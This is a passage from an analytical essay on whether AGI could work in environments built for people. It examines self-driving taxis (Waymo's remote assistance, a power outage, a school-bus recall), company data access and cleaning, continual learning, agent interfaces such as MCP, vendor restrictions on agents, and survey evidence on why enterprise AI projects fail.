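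Defenders of enveloping can reply that people had to arrange those places too. Builders make steps to suit human legs and put door handles where hands can reach them. Offices have lights because people can't see in the dark, and labels because people can read. Even the car, which seems to go wherever its driver likes, needs petrol stations, as Floridi points out. On this view, people overlook these arrangements because they fit human needs so well, and there is no unarranged workplace for a sufficiently capable worker to enter.

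The reply is historically accurate, but it partly supports the other side. If builders have already arranged the world for human abilities, a robot with the same abilities could use the stairs and door handles at no extra cost. The reply works only for machines whose abilities differ from ours in some way that matters for the job.

AGI could easily be such a machine, because most definitions of it concern mental work and don't require a body. An excellent accountant who uses a wheelchair may be unable to reach an upstairs office until the owner installs a lift, and a brilliant AI in a wheeled robot would also be stuck at the bottom of the stairs. Companies may also have good reasons to choose robots that don't resemble people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that no single robot fits every task, and that wheels work well indoors while a humanoid may be better on uneven ground.

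How much a building must change to suit a wheeled robot would then depend on what people had already built there for other reasons. An old house with narrow stairs might need expensive changes, while a hospital might need almost none because it has wide doors, smooth floors and large lifts for moving patients in their beds.

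## Self-driving cars: better driving and better prepared streets

Engineers have been trying to make cars drive themselves on public roads since the 1980s, which makes driving the longest-running practical test of whether to improve a machine or prepare the place where it works. It is also an unusually clear test because human ability is enough for the job. A competent driver can rent a car in an unfamiliar city and drive it without any special preparation.

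### Musk, Ng and Brooks

In July 2021 a Tesla owner teased Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, about self-driving software that always seemed to be two weeks away. Musk replied that self-driving in general "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" and that he hadn't expected it to be so hard, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Didn't Realize How Hard Self-Driving Would Be*. In a related post, quoted by Gizmodo, he said this was because roads are "designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning human brains and eyes. If he is right, a car needs something close to human sight and judgement, and a car that has them can use the roads as they are.

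Andrew Ng, whose venture fund invested in driverless start-ups, took nearly the opposite view in 2018. When The Verge asked him about pedestrians on pogo sticks, he said many teams' cars could probably handle one at a crossing, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous (quoted in Eschaton, 2018). He said companies should therefore work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", instead of building AI to solve the pogo-stick problem. This advice applies enveloping to people, and Streetsblog USA (2018) reported that he gave Bloomberg much the same advice for pedestrians.

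In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks agreed that driverless cars were a long way off but objected to Ng's remedy. The cars were supposed to end traffic deaths, but now it seemed that everyone else would have to change first. Brooks argued that if we could change how everybody behaves, we should do it today and save those lives without waiting for the cars. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Gary Marcus accused Ng of "redefining the goal posts". He added that if cars are safe only when kept completely apart from people, we already have that technology in trains.

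Brooks's argument works well against a plan that needs everybody's cooperation, but it is much weaker against preparations a company can make by itself. The most successful driverless service relies heavily on such preparations.

### How a Waymo ride works

That service is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as coming next, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

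Before Waymo carries passengers in a new city, it maps the streets in detail, including the lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights. It also sets a boundary and carries passengers only between places inside it. In September, this area was more than 330 square miles around San Francisco but only about 50 in Houston, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

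During the ride, software in the car drives. It combines camera images with readings from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It then predicts what everyone nearby will do next and chooses a speed and a path. The map gives the position of a crossing, but the software has to predict whether a child beside it is about to step into the road.

If the software is unsure, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents don't watch the cars continuously, and that the software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the agents work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and only a special US team that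 handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car. Between rides, the cars return to depots, where people charge, clean and repair them.

The on-board driving is the car's own capability, and the rest consists of arrangements that support it. AGI might make some of these arrangements unnecessary. A taxi driver who has just moved to Houston would want a phone with directions, but she wouldn't need a map of every kerb, a 50-square-mile boundary or someone in Michigan to answer questions about the road. These arrangements make up for abilities that the car lacks or that Waymo doesn't yet trust. A system that drove as well as she does in unfamiliar places could in principle do without them. It would still need the depot, because a car without hands can't mop up a spilled drink, however good its software is.

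Almost none of this changes the street. Amazon put its warehouse robots behind fences, whereas Waymo records the street as it is and limits where its cars go. But some people have had to adapt. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. Ng proposed something similar on a larger scale, for the general public.

### From a perfect ride to a product

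Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had a perfect ride in one of Waymo's cars in about 2014. A friend who worked at the company took him around Palo Alto. He thought the technology was very close to being ready, but it took many more years to become a product.

Karpathy explains this as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. In his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the one before, and he estimated that his team got through two or three in his five years at Tesla. He said the gap between demonstration and product is especially wide in driving because the consequences of failure are so serious. Musk had made a similar point to Fortune (2015), saying that demonstration software is easy but production software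 is hard.

A perfect ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles, in the cities where it has enough data. A car that had one every 10,000 miles would be about 26 times as dangerous as the average driver, but it would still complete a 30-mile demonstration without an injury crash 99.7% of the time.

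A self-driving car must drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash before we can be 95% confident that it has fewer per mile than human drivers do. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which are much rarer, it must drive about 14 million miles without one.

Karpathy also warned that an empty driver's seat can mislead, because companies have moved some of the people to places where passengers can't see them. Waymo has clearly removed most of the drivers, since it has only one remote agent for every 43 cars. But a passenger in 2014 who saw only the driving would not have known how much of the eventual product would be maps, depots and people answering questions.

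### Tesla's attempt to do without the maps

Tesla has tried to replace much of this preparation for each city with a huge amount of training on driving in general. It relies on cameras, whereas competing technologies also need other sensors, according to a company filing quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*. It also tries to do without maps as detailed as Waymo's, and trains its software on driving by its customers' cars. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Musk put the training data needed for safe unsupervised driving at roughly 10 billion miles. If this approach works, Tesla could open in a new city much more cheaply than Waymo can.

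Tesla is well behind Waymo. In August 2026 Tesla's taxis in Austin finally seemed to be running without human supervision (Bonk (2026), *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September the company announced that its taxis had driven more than a million miles with no safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By late November Waymo was driving 6 million miles a week, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, enough to cover Tesla's September total in little more than a day.

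A million miles is just enough to draw a tentative conclusion about injuries overall, but far too little to judge serious injuries. If Tesla's cars had no injury crashes in that distance, they would probably have a lower rate of injury crashes than the average driver in Waymo's cities. The total mileage more than doubled in about six weeks, so there may eventually be enough to judge serious injuries too.

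Tesla has also arranged some outside help for its cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports Tesla's statement that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's agents mostly give advice, so Tesla's staff have the larger role in this respect.

Tesla's most ambitious product is the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The company says customers may receive the first ones by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) argues in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers won't be able to use them. The owner of an ordinary Tesla can take over wherever the software isn't good enough or isn't allowed to drive alone, but a Cybercab's owner would have to wait until it is.

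### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes the software first requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer.

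In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, Waymo (2026) said the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind, so some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It had already begun calling cars back at around 3 p.m. because its facilities were losing power too.

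Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car, although Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, and first responders moved two cars.

One agent can look after 43 cars as long as the cars need help at different times. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help with the same question on the same evening. As with grouped mistakes in a long task, the average need for help is a poor guide to the need on the worst day.

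Waymo blames a rule from its early days that made its cars request confirmation as a precaution. The rule had worked in smaller power cuts, but the fleet had become too large for it. The company now marks areas that have lost power, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

The cars could already take their turn at such a junction, and had done so thousands of times that day, but a rule about when to ask a human held some of them up. The new-employee test would suggest that they lacked ability, since a taxi driver would have gone through without phoning anyone. However, a much more capable car would also have waited if Waymo had kept that rule. Greater ability would mainly have given the company a reason to drop the rule sooner.

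A car's own driving ability matters more if it can't reach remote agents, because hiring more of them wouldn't help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars stuck in the road.

### The school buses

In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

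Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, traces this to a conflict between two sensible rules. The company's software is also designed to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, it sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off.

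Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and by 17 November the company had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars. The fix made the cars prioritize waiting for the bus over getting out of the way. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but nobody had crashed. When Waymo filed the recall in December, the cars already had the new software.

This was an ordinary driving error, and better software fixed it without any change to the roads or the buses. But a software update had also caused the error, so software does not always improve steadily. The rule about priority vehicles was older and had caused no such harm before. Every car received the faulty update and, a few weeks later, the fix, whereas police have to correct careless human drivers one at a time.

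The Austin school district also wanted to change the cars' surroundings. It asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving until the company could be sure its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This would have prevented violations near schools at those times however badly the cars drove, but it would also have left those areas without service.

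The fix didn't end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes preliminary findings about an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

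So the agent who was meant to catch the car's mistakes made one instead. Markey's investigation cites the case as evidence against the industry's assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture, but that seems unlikely because Waymo's typical one-way delay to its American centres is about 150 milliseconds. A better-trained agent could have prevented the mistake, and so could a car that recognized the bus's signals without help. Such a car would also work when no agent is free.

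### Have the driving errors shrunk?

Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers several times as its mileage has grown. The first figure below comes from TechYes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023). The second comes from an earlier Waymo safety update, the third from its June 2026 update, and the last from its current safety page, which covers driving through June 2026.

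| Miles without a driver | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 85% | – |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | 82% | 95% |

By the latest figures, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where average drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent. This happened without anyone teaching pedestrians to be lawful and considerate, so on this point Brooks was right to expect the cars to cope with people as they are.

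Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it publishes the data so that others can check them. For the human injury rate, it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. A bigger limitation is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the results are weak evidence of how the same software would do elsewhere. The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and a taxi company would try to hire better-than-average drivers.

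Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has hardly changed since 2023, perhaps partly because many of the remaining crashes are hard for Waymo to prevent. Nearly half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and the comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where a careful driver has more control, are 96% rarer for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo has also kept its advantage while expanding into new cities, which probably required some improvement in its driving.

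California's figures, which count even slight contact, give a clearer sign of recent progress. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, although Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles. The rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest of the seven quarters published in this format.

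The cars' need for help didn't fall, though. In California, remote staff helped cars that had stopped 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 800 times for every collision. That is about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and most of these requests may have been routine. But these figures are the best public evidence, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

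### Has each city become easier to prepare?

Waymo has been opening cities faster. It had ten markets in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, 13 at the start of September and 15 by late October. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February that the company sometimes goes from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, though it takes longer where no rules for driverless cars exist (Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* summarizes the interview). Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo also expanded its service boundaries in October, adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week. That is about five times the area it served in Houston in September.

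Better driving software probably explains part of this. A car that can deal with cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans in San Francisco doesn't have to learn about them from scratch in Denver. The streets still need mapping, but a car that drives well can start with fewer local tests. Practice also helps, since a company that has mapped ten cities should map the eleventh faster even if its cars drive no better.

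The boundaries can also shrink. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, then reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September. Waymo last announced a nationwide figure in March, when it reported 500,000 paid rides a week. FutureSearch estimates that the number was between 550,000 and 700,000 by late November, well short of the million that Waymo had aimed for by the end of the year.

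Waymo also now has far more money to spend, so opening cities faster doesn't prove that each one takes less work. It raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo doesn't publish how many hours of mapping, testing and depot work a new city requires. If Denver took a tenth of the work that Phoenix did, better software and experience have replaced much of the manual work. If it took nearly as much, Waymo has mostly been paying for the same preparation in more places at once.

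## Data, software and unwritten knowledge inside organisations

A company's records are harder to reach than the street data Waymo collects. Waymo can map a street without asking the people who live there, but a company's records are behind passwords, in filing cabinets and on different departments' machines. Some of what an AI would need to know isn't recorded anywhere.

Sarah Constantin, who worked for the data company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, said in 2024 that before a manufacturer can use AI on its own data, someone must obtain the data, digitize any paper records, clean it into a consistent format, and build systems to store and query it. She therefore doubted that very advanced models would transform such companies overnight. She thought the work was worth doing, but that it moves only as fast as people negotiate and learn.

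### Getting hold of the data

In a chip factory, each machine probably stores its own measurements, and the team that runs one machine may be unable to see the data from another. Engineers follow a few measurements and ignore or delete the rest. Other manufacturers still rely on paper. Constantin had heard of a large aerospace company that kept its aircraft quality test results as scans of handwritten forms, so nobody could easily check whether a fault was becoming more common.

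Getting data is mostly negotiation, because the people who control it often have reasons to refuse. Chipmakers worry about industrial espionage, and some of their factories are not connected to any outside network. Two departments may have contradictory security rules. Employees may suspect the new software will replace them or make their work look bad, and many are just busy. One company Constantin dealt with expected would-be suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room for its data before it had agreed to buy anything. She found that selling software to a large company for millions of dollars could be easier than getting the data needed to deliver it.

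Palantir responded by sending at least a third of its staff, by Constantin's estimate, to customers' sites, where they set up the software, taught employees to use it and negotiated for access. Until 2016, Palantir had more of these "forward deployed engineers" than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). It looked for commercial customers in such serious trouble that their executives would force changes through. Its engineers also made themselves useful to front-line workers, who then put pressure on their own bosses. Middle managers who didn't want an outsider on their territory therefore faced demands from both executives and front-line workers.

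Access didn't solve every problem. At one customer, about ten data scientists produced a risk score for another department, but the head of that department didn't believe in statistics and threw it away, so a better model would only have improved a score that nobody used.

Constantin's account comes from one supplier's experience, and companies in a crisis are probably worse organized than most. A young firm that has always kept its records online would have less to negotiate and almost nothing to digitize. But older firms with old machines make up much of the economy.

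### Two identical columns

Much of data cleaning is dull work, such as removing stray commas or putting dates into one format, but some of it depends on knowing what the data refer to. In Constantin's example, a table has two identical columns. They may be one sensor's output recorded twice, in which case deleting one is safe. Or they may come from two sensors that agreed because a setting that would have let them differ was off.

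Suppose the table comes from a furnace with two heating zones, and both columns show the same temperature, to the nearest degree, in all 10,000 rows. We can compare the two explanations with Bayes' rule:

odds of a copy after seeing the data = odds before × P(match | copy) ÷ P(match | two sensors, setting off)

The two columns are certain to match if one is a copy, and almost certain to match if the furnace has two sensors but the setting keeps both zones at the same temperature. Seeing them match therefore leaves the odds between the two explanations almost unchanged. Another 10,000 rows from the same run wouldn't help, and neither would a cleverer analyst. If the analyst wrongly guesses that the second column is a copy and sets up a program that always drops it, the company will lose its record of one zone as soon as somebody changes the setting.

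Constantin concluded that software alone can't remove this kind of ambiguity, which is true of software that sees only the table. But an agent could also read the furnace's manual, look for an older run with the setting on, or email the engineer who maintains it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that already does some of this. Astra fills in routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the result, and can do other work while it waits. If nobody replies, it makes a sensible assumption where that seems appropriate but holds off on decisions with serious consequences.

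The agent then has to recognize that deleting a column is such a decision. It could also avoid the decision by keeping both columns and noting that they may be duplicates, which takes only a little storage.

Asking questions takes up other people's time. If 2% of the factory's 5,000 columns need explaining, an engineer who spends ten minutes on each will need about 17 hours. A competent new employee would have to ask much the same questions, so an AGI that only matched the employee would need to ask about as many. A stronger system might ask fewer because it could work out more of the answers from manuals and old runs.

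### Which of the four steps AI can take over

Constantin tried using the chatbots of 2024 to clean data and found it quicker to write the scripts herself. This part of her account has probably aged most, since models now write and test such scripts routinely. The other steps have moved at different speeds:

| Step | What models can do in late 2026 | What an AGI could add | What it would still need |
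|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain | Use the data that someone has opened to them | Find out who holds the rest and ask for it | The holders' consent |
| Digitize | Read most clear scans | Ask the author about illegible entries | Someone to scan the paper |
| Clean | Fix formats and write scripts | Ask what ambiguous data mean | Staff time for answers |
| Store and serve | Write much of the database code | Run the whole project | A budget and approval |

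OpenAI's results for Astra show how quickly the middle of this list is changing. On a test of turning images of string quartet scores into machine-readable notation, Astra scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jump of that size suggests that digitizing unusual documents will soon be a minor problem wherever the page is legible, although sheet music differs from a factory's paperwork. Astra also scored 63.9% on OpenAI's own set of database migration tasks, up from 42.7%, but only 40.9% on a set of data science tasks.

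Better models have helped least with obtaining data. An AGI could write a polite, well-informed request and follow it up tirelessly. It is less certain that it could do what Palantir's engineers did, because they won people over partly by turning up and being helpful. Employees who fear losing their jobs to a machine also have more reason to refuse the machine than to refuse a visiting engineer. Companies train their staff to distrust persuasive strangers who ask for data, because many thefts begin that way, and they might just tighten the rules in response to a more persuasive AI.

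### The macrophage on the slide

Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist didn't expect AI to take over her work soon. As an example, she said she looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning and that they could easily train a model for it.

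Patel thinks both of them were right about the dot, but that the researcher missed what makes human workers valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so a model trained on one laboratory's slides might do badly on another's. A new worker doesn't need a special training programme. She looks at some slides, a colleague corrects her, and after a while she can read them. The next day she picks up another local skill the same way.

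If a laboratory paid $30,000 to label images and train a model that saved $3,000 of a researcher's time each year, it would take ten years to recover the cost, and by then the laboratory would probably have changed how it prepares its slides. The same laboratory might have a hundred small tasks like this. Training a separate model for each would cost far more than employing someone who can learn them all.

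One objection is that training a skill into a model once, for everybody, is more efficient than having every copy learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but not for skills that only one company needs.

The biologist could now show a general-purpose model twenty labelled dots and ask it about the next one, with no training. This may well work for macrophages, but she would have to choose the examples and, unless someone built a system to store them, supply them again each time. She would have to do the same for the other ninety-nine tasks, and at some point it would be easier to do the work herself.

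#### How models carry knowledge forward

In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers were already working on two ways around the problem. They could keep notes outside the model and leave it unchanged, or retrain the model on what happened at work.

AI agents now keep much better notes. Agents on long jobs used to summarize their work whenever their context window filled up, and each summary could lose a detail, such as why an earlier fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can instead carry notes from one stretch of work to the next and search earlier stretches for anything the notes left out. At launch in September, this feature was experimental and users had to switch it on. Models have also become better at using very long inputs, a weakness Patel had complained about. In a test where the model must retrieve a specified one of eight similar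 items from a text of roughly half a million to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%.

Notes work well for knowledge that fits into a sentence. Once somebody has explained the supplier's separate delivery bills to the invoice agent, the agent can write the rule down and look it up next month. It is harder to write down how to recognize a macrophage. An experienced biologist may recognize one immediately without being able to explain how, and the agent can't record a rule that nobody can state. It could save example images instead, but choosing examples that cover the difficult cases takes some of the same skill.

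Retraining could in principle teach a model this kind of judgement, because it changes the model itself. The main technical difficulty is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT observed this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They had a model write its own training material from a passage and then trained the model on that material. The model became better at answering questions about the passage without rereading it, but as it learned from more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

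Astra learns very well within a single task. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the human baseline. So models can now work out an unfamiliar environment about as efficiently as people do, at least when the environment is small and tidy. The games don't test whether a model remembers what it learned after a month of other work, as the laboratory and the accounts department need it to.

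In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would release something in 2026 and call it continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, like GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, but to fall short of how people learn. Astra's searchable notes are roughly that much progress, although OpenAI presents them as a way to handle long sessions.

By the new-employee test, this gap is a shortcoming of the AI, so AGI would by definition close it. People who expect AGI to remove today's failures have a strong case here. An AGI would still need someone to correct it, as an employee does, because neither will improve if colleagues never mention that half of the dots were wrong.

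### Screens made for people, interfaces made for agents

An agent that knows the job still has to operate the company's software, and it can do so in two ways.

An AI agent can use the same screens as people. It receives a picture of the screen, decides where to click or what to type, then receives a new picture and continues. No one has to change the software, so this works even on an old in-house program whose developers left years ago.

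Developers can instead build an interface for agents. The best-known standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and its main competitors later adopted. A developer writes a small program, called a server, that sits between the agent and an application. The server gives the agent a list of the actions it can take, with a description of each and the information it requires. To look up a purchase order, the agent sends a request with the order's number and gets the contents back as text, without having to find a button on a screen.

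Using the screen fits the hope that AGI could use a world built for people, but it is slow. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. MCP is a form of enveloping, since developers rebuild part of the software around the machine. An MCP interface is much quicker than a screen, but someone must build and maintain it, and the agent can do only what the developer included. That limit can also be useful, for example to keep the invoice agent from sending payments, whereas an agent that uses a clerk's screen can press any button the clerk can.

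A more capable agent would need interfaces less but might still prefer to use them. Companies pay to connect programs when there are many figures to transfer, even though people could copy them by hand.

#### The newest scores

Agents have overtaken the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, the older version of this test. It has 369 tasks on a desktop computer, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings, and people complete 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% by August 2026.

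On the newer OSWorld 2.1, Fable 5.2 has the best score, 89.3%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 87.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5%, the lowest of the five models that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so Fable 5.2 may have completed well under 89% of the tasks. They also come from the test's offline set, which leaves out tasks that need the internet, so they don't measure how well agents handle the logins and bot defences of live websites.

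Agents do less well on tests closer to office work. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%. Anthropic's best score has nearly tripled within a few months, from 17.4% with Fable 5 to 51.4% with Fable 5.2. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). At this rate, agents' difficulty using software may soon cause very few of their failures.

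### What still keeps an agent out

Even an agent that could use every program perfectly would still need a login, and many companies protect theirs by sending a code to the employee's phone. The company can give the agent its own account, but software vendors often charge per user and forbid account sharing, so the company may have to buy another licence or negotiate new terms.

Websites also use *bot barriers* to keep automated visitors out. Some ask the visitor to solve a puzzle, and others look for mouse movements or traffic that don't seem human. Models can solve many of the puzzles, but if agents get past a barrier, the site's owner can build a different one. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop for people through their Amazon accounts. The dispute was about what the agent should be allowed to do, not whether it was capable of shopping.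 Amazon complained that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary person's browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer.

Software vendors can also restrict access to a company's data. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms for Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies' software from copying and storing messages in bulk, even if the customer agreed. A new employee can read old Slack messages, but an AI supplied by another company might not be allowed to search them, even though it could read them much faster. Patel's idea that an AGI would get to know a company by reading its entire message history therefore depends on the vendor's permission as well as the employer's.

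Software vendors may have honest reasons, such as security, for restricting AI agents' access to data, but a vendor that sells its own AI assistant also benefits from keeping competing agents out. More capable agents could strengthen that incentive because they would be more dangerous competitors. Customers who want to use those agents could equally become angry enough to switch to a vendor that allows them.

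AI companies restrict their agents too. At launch, large organizations could use Astra only after an administrator enabled it, and OpenAI warned that its safety checks could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. An employer that has dealt with all of this still has to decide what the agent is authorized to do with its access, which is a separate problem.

A person without an account would fail too, but it is unfair to compare an AI with a person who has one, because vendors designed their licences, puzzles and terms to let people in.

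### Why company AI projects fail

Surveys suggest that companies mostly report problems other than the AI being unable to do the work. This is some evidence that capability isn't the main problem, but the surveys' methods leave plenty of room for doubt.

Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed more than 1,100 senior decision-makers at medium and large organizations about their AI projects. Mitchell (2026), in *Most AI projects stall at pilot stage, survey finds*, reports that 35% said projects had failed and 43% said theirs were still stuck in the pilot stage. Projects still in the pilot stage may yet succeed, so the combined 78% is not a failure rate. Almost a third of respondents said they still didn't understand how to make AI work. Just over a quarter named structural issues as a barrier to being ready, according to ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing*.

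The software advisory firm Solvd surveyed 500 technology chiefs at large American companies in December. More than half said they were at least somewhat likely to shut down an AI pilot for poor performance in 2026. Channel Dive attributes the disappointing results to a lack of supporting infrastructure and governance. HCLTech, another technology services firm, surveyed 467 executives and announced that 43% of major AI initiatives would fail. Enterprise DNA's *43% of Enterprise AI Projects Will Fail, Study Finds* repeats this as a finding, but the figure is the executives' expectation, not a count of failed projects.

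All three firms sell something meant to help with the problem they found. Their figures may still be accurate, but the firms had little reason to ask whether customers would do better to wait for the next model.

Explanations for why AI projects fail also depend on who is asked. When the research organization RAND interviewed 65 AI practitioners in 2023, 84% gave causes related to leadership, rather than model performance, as the main reason, according to IntuitionLabs. Data scientists may find it easier to blame their managers than their models, while executives are tempted to blame the models.

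#### A study of successes

For *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, a Stanford study of 51 AI deployments, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) interviewed executives and project leaders at 41 organizations in nine industries and seven countries. In 77% of cases, the hardest problems were change management, data quality and work redesign rather than the technology (MCPBundles' *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*).

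The People Space's *What 51 real AI deployments reveal about where value actually comes from* describes a company that tried to use AI for recruiting and failed. It hadn't dealt properly with bias, and it had expected AI to fix a process that needed redesigning first. For the second attempt, its leaders mapped the process and chose a problem that recruiters badly wanted to solve. Screening time fell from three hours per role to three minutes. This case is more informative than an opinion survey because the same company failed and then succeeded, though the models may also have improved between the two attempts.

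A bigger weakness is that the study included only successes. According to AI Native Landscape's *What 51 Successful AI Deployments Actually Have in Common*, every deployment had to be in regular use and to have produced measurable value for at least three months. If a model couldn't do a job, the company would have dropped the project, and the study would have excluded it.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 projects fail because the model isn't good enough. The other 40 succeed, and the teams behind 77% of them, about 31, report that the organization was the hardest part. The study would then be accurate about the successes, even though the model's ability had decided the outcome of most projects. Nobody knows the real proportions, so we can't use the 77% to estimate how many of today's failures AGI would remove.

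The figure also groups different causes together as "organizational". An AGI could do much of the work of cleaning bad data, as it could with the furnace's columns, but it couldn't make a department head trust its results.

#### Did better models reduce the failures?

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites an S&P Global finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a single year. Models improved a lot during that year, so if ability alone decided success, the share should have fallen. But companies were also starting many more projects, some of them careless, and their boards were losing patience with the cost. The rise shows that better models don't automatically bring better results, though they may still help.

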